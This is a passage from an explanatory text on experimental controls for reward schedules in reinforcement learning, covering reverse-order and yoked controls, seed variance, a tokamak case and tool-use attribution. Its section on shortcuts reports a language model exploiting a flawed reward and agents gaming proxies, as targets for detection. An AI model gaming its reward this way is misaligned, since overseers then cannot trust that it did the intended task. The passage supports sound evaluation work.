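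Testing a schedule in reverse order can overturn a conclusion that the other controls seem to support. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares ways of spending a budget of 80 candidate rewards in Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code. One schedule tried 40 candidates in the first round, then 20, 10, 5 and 5. On the three tasks with room for improvement, its success rate was 6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1 to 11) than with a constant 16 per round, the schedule's average. The reverse schedule, with 5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 candidates, beat the same constant by 10 points, so the first schedule's gain does not show that it is better to explore widely at first.

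Comparing a schedule with its reverse can also make the schedule look better than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), an agent practised the six segments of the game's first level in various orders. It won 94.7 per cent of games with the original order and 48.5 per cent with the reverse. Ten random orders averaged 89.0 per cent, so most of the difference came from the reverse order being unusually bad. Reversing a schedule that fades out a reward bonus adds another problem, because training then ends with the bonus at its heaviest. Ending every group of runs with a period of training on the task reward alone would remove that difference.

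The timing control helps show how precisely a designer has to place a switch. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* moved its switch to 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps, and concluded that the first phase has to be long enough for the robot to learn the base reward, but that the exact timing of the switch matters little after that.

To test a schedule driven by measurements, one can record its weights in one run and replay them in another with a different random seed. The new agent gets the same changes at the same updates, but they no longer respond to its own progress. Psychologists call this a yoked control. *DHRCL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write code, reports a similar comparison. Changing stages according to the trend in the reward worked better than changing them at preset points, which favours measured switching unless the preset points were badly chosen.

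### An invented comparison

In an invented example, a robot has to open a drawer and earns a bonus the first time it touches the handle in each episode. The designer trains ten agents under each of four rewards, with 10,000 updates per agent, then counts how often they open the drawer in the same test episodes.

| Training reward | Average success | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
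| Task reward alone | 31% | 12 points |
| Bonus weight falls from 0.2 to 0 | 68% | 9 points |
| Constant bonus weight of 0.1 | 70% | 9 points |
| Bonus weight rises from 0 to 0.2 | 52% | 14 points |

The schedule beats the task reward alone by 37 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 27 to 47, so the bonus clearly helps. This comparison doesn't show whether fading the bonus out helps, which requires comparing the schedule with a constant bonus set to the schedule's average. The schedule is 2 points worse than that constant bonus, with an interval from 10 points worse to 6 points better, so there is no evidence that fading helps.

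The rising bonus has the same average weight but does much worse, probably because these robots get almost no bonus early on, when they most need help finding the handle. The constant bonus provides that help from the start, which may explain why it does about as well as the fading bonus. The results don't prove that the two are equally good, since a 5-point advantage for fading would still fit the data. A designer can choose the constant bonus unless a difference of that size matters, in which case more runs are needed.

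### Equal budgets and misleading signals

Every method in such a comparison needs the same amount of training and the same number of tuning attempts. Schedules have more settings than a constant weight, so designers tend to try more versions of them, which makes a good result by luck more likely. Extra stages also count as training, which is one reason the gain from the two-stage tool training described earlier is hard to interpret.

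Bahrpeyma, who finished his literature search in August 2026, proposes equal tuning budgets as part of a reporting standard for rewards that change during training. He asks for at least three baselines: no shaping, the best fixed potential, and the proposed method with its adaptation frozen. The best fixed potential is harder to beat than a constant weight set to the average, because the average is only one of the constants a designer might have tried. The frozen version keeps the shaping signal but stops revising it, which separates the value of the signal from the value of changing it. For a bonus that fades to zero, the designer also has to say when the freeze happens, because freezing it at its final value would leave no bonus.

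He also recommends at least one run with a deliberately misleading shaping signal, to see how badly the method fails when the designer is wrong. Another criterion covers tasks that researchers made harder by removing the frequent rewards from an easier benchmark. These tasks may keep a smooth structure that a learned shaping term can exploit, so success on them may not carry over to tasks whose rewards are naturally rare. His standard doesn't include running the schedule in reverse order or making the same change at a different time.

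Bahrpeyma did not check how many published experiments meet these criteria. He also found no benchmark that combines naturally rare rewards, prior knowledge whose quality can be adjusted, changing targets, and long tasks built from smaller ones. He did not search the literature systematically, so he may have missed one.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs with identical settings can end far apart, as the runs in the coding environment with a known loophole did. A standard formula gives the number of runs per method needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

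$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about training language models, does this calculation for a measured $\sigma$ of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 takes 44, and a gain of 2 takes about 99. Neither the variation between checkpoints of one run nor the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions can substitute for $\sigma$. Testing one agent on more questions gives a more precise estimate of its performance, but doesn't show how much performance varies between seeds.

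The number of runs needed depends a lot on the setting. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which covers code generation, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the formula gives only four runs to detect a 2-point gain. Three runs give a poor estimate of $\sigma$, since the true value could be half the estimate or six times as large, but several reward settings gave similarly small values.

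In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed varied by up to 7.7 points in accuracy, more than the effect of any data or method change the researchers tested. They recommend measuring this spread before running any ablations. It also has to be measured separately for each outcome. Across the same three seeds, the language in which the model reasoned never varied, but the share of attempts without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

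An effect can be statistically significant within one training run and reverse in another. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and measured how strongly its decisions depended on its stated reasoning. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each significant by the test used within that run. A study with only the second run would therefore have reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other two.

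For simulated robots with safety limits, *CRAX* (2026) reports an average 95 per cent interval of about ±90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. The researchers find little benefit in using more than five on most tasks. Five is reasonable for ranking methods that differ a lot, but ±22 per cent is too much uncertainty to tell whether a schedule improved the score by 5 per cent.

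### Five runs on a simulated tokamak

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained agents in simulation to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion research machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. To make the plasma's shape more accurate, they varied how strictly the reward penalised errors. The baseline reward was moderately strict, while a narrow reward was high only when errors were very small. The schedule started looser than the baseline, tightened over 6 million updates until it matched the narrow reward, and stayed there for the last 40 per cent of training.

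In the first task, the agent only had to hold a simple plasma in its starting shape. The table gives averages over five training runs with 95 per cent intervals.

| Reward | Shape error (cm) | Error in plasma current (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
| Narrow from the start | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
| Schedule | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The schedule was meant to reduce the shape error, but it beat the baseline by only 0.077 cm, much less than the uncertainty in either average. Detecting a true advantage of that size would take about 75 runs per reward, if the intervals reflect the spread between runs in the usual way. Comparing the schedule with a control that used its final values from the start was far more informative. The control had less than half the schedule's shape error, and the two intervals do not overlap, so the gradual tightening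 increased the error on this task.

Tracey and colleagues suspect that the critic could not keep up with the changing reward. They also point out that the agent explored less as training went on, which left it less able to adapt. The replay buffer may have contributed, because the program did not recalculate old rewards when the formula changed. Tracey and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

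The same control had the opposite result on a harder task, in which the agent had to move the plasma through a series of shapes and bring together two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma vanishes. Agents trained with the narrow reward from the start mostly failed to form the shape, and their average position error was 1.199 cm. Training first with the baseline reward and then with the narrow one reduced the error to 0.289 cm, compared with 0.669 cm for the baseline. Because the second phase added training, the team also ran a control with the same extra training on the unchanged reward, which reached 0.541 cm. Changing the reward therefore lowered the error by 47 per cent, while the reduction from the baseline, which includes the effect of extra training, was 57 per cent.

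In the first task, the agent starts at the goal, so it hardly needs to explore and can learn from a strict reward immediately. In the second, it has to find the right shapes before it can learn anything from a strict reward. A schedule that loses to a control on an easy task may therefore still be useful on a hard one.

### Looking for shortcuts

Scoring an agent on the task reward does not reveal a shortcut that also earns that reward without achieving the intended goal, or one that happens to work in the test episodes.

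One test is to remove the bonus and continue training. A behaviour that served only to collect the bonus should become rarer without reducing the success rate, as long as the agent still tries alternatives. But a useless, harmless habit may persist, and a shortcut that disappears may be easy to relearn. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers switched a language model that had learned to exploit a flawed reward to a correct one. The hacking rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, and later to 0.03. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and the rate reached 0.25 in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The few remaining hacks may explain some of this speed, because training could reinforce them immediately.

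Another test changes the setting so that the shortcut and the task require different actions. If a robot may have learned to trip a sensor instead of walking through the door, the tester can move the sensor away from the door and see which one the robot approaches. Testing on rotated documents exposes the shortcut of naming the original image as the correct one, because that answer is wrong for them. The held-out scenarios for the security agents worked similarly, because an exploit that succeeded in training might not apply there.

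Both tests require someone to suspect a particular shortcut, and people usually find one by reading sampled attempts. A reader needs about 60 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5 per cent of them, and about 300 for one that occurs in 1 per cent. It helps to read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing model without their added penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1 to 59 per cent. Naming the forum is harmless in itself, but the increase shows a fixed habit spreading in text that the reward model never scores.

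### What a rewarded action contributes

If a designer rewards a model for using a tool, accuracy and tool use may rise together even though the tool does little. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two by testing every checkpoint twice, with and without a tool for zooming in on images. They then sorted the questions whose results changed:

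$$\text{accuracy with tool} - \text{accuracy without} = \text{gains} - \text{harms}$$

A gain is a question the model gets right only when the tool is available, and a harm is one it gets right only when the tool is absent. Gains and harms each divide further by whether the model called the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt can change an answer by itself.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. When the tool is available, the model calls it on 30 of the 50 questions it would otherwise get wrong and corrects 10 of them. It also calls the tool on 25 of the 50 it would otherwise get right and gets 5 of them wrong, for a net gain of 5 correct answers. If a bonus leads the model to call the tool on every question, and the rates of correction and damage stay the same, it corrects about 17 answers and spoils 10. Tool use nearly doubles,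 but the net gain rises only to about 7.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL (seven billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (eight billion), only the second of which had practised with this tool before. They rewarded only correct answers, and average accuracy without the tool rose from 48.4 to 63.6 per cent in the first model and from 53.0 to 68.1 per cent in the second. Models trained the same way without the tool reached 64.4 and 67.8 per cent, so practice with the tool did not cause that improvement. Over all of training, Ma and colleagues attribute 30 per cent of the change in the first model's performance to the tool, and 22 per cent in the second's. Most of the tool-related improvement came from the tool doing less harm, while the gains from using it levelled off or shrank.

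They also tried a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a tool call. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, both on questions it would have failed and on questions it could already answer. Both the gains and the harms from its calls rose, much as in the invented example. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL.

Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the zoom tool, both before and after training, and still failed with it. In a sample of 100 where the model had not called the tool, they judged that it should have done so in 82. In the 99 cases where it had called the tool, it zoomed in on the wrong region in 52 and found the right region but still answered wrongly in 37. A bonus for calling the tool could help with the missed calls, but a simple one also encourages unnecessary calls.

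Progress on hard questions is difficult to measure because the set of questions a model fails changes during training. Qwen2.5-VL's tool calls became much more successful on the questions it had failed at the start, but hardly improved on the questions it still failed without the tool at each later checkpoint. The first result partly reflects questions the model had learned to answer without any tool, and the second covers a set that kept getting harder as the model learned the easier questions, so a fair report should include both.

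Some of the counted gains may also be luck, since any change to the prompt can make an uncertain answer right or wrong. People and a second AI model checked whether the zoomed image plausibly explained the correct answer in the final gains. Both agreed that it did in 93 per cent of Qwen3-VL's cases, but in only 63 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's. Luck affects the net effect less, because lucky corrections and unlucky errors tend to cancel out.

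Ma and colleagues suggest rewarding tool calls that correct a failure and penalising those that spoil a success, but they did not train a model this way. The training program would have to generate a second set of answers without the tool, to measure how the model does on each question unaided, and update them as the model improves.
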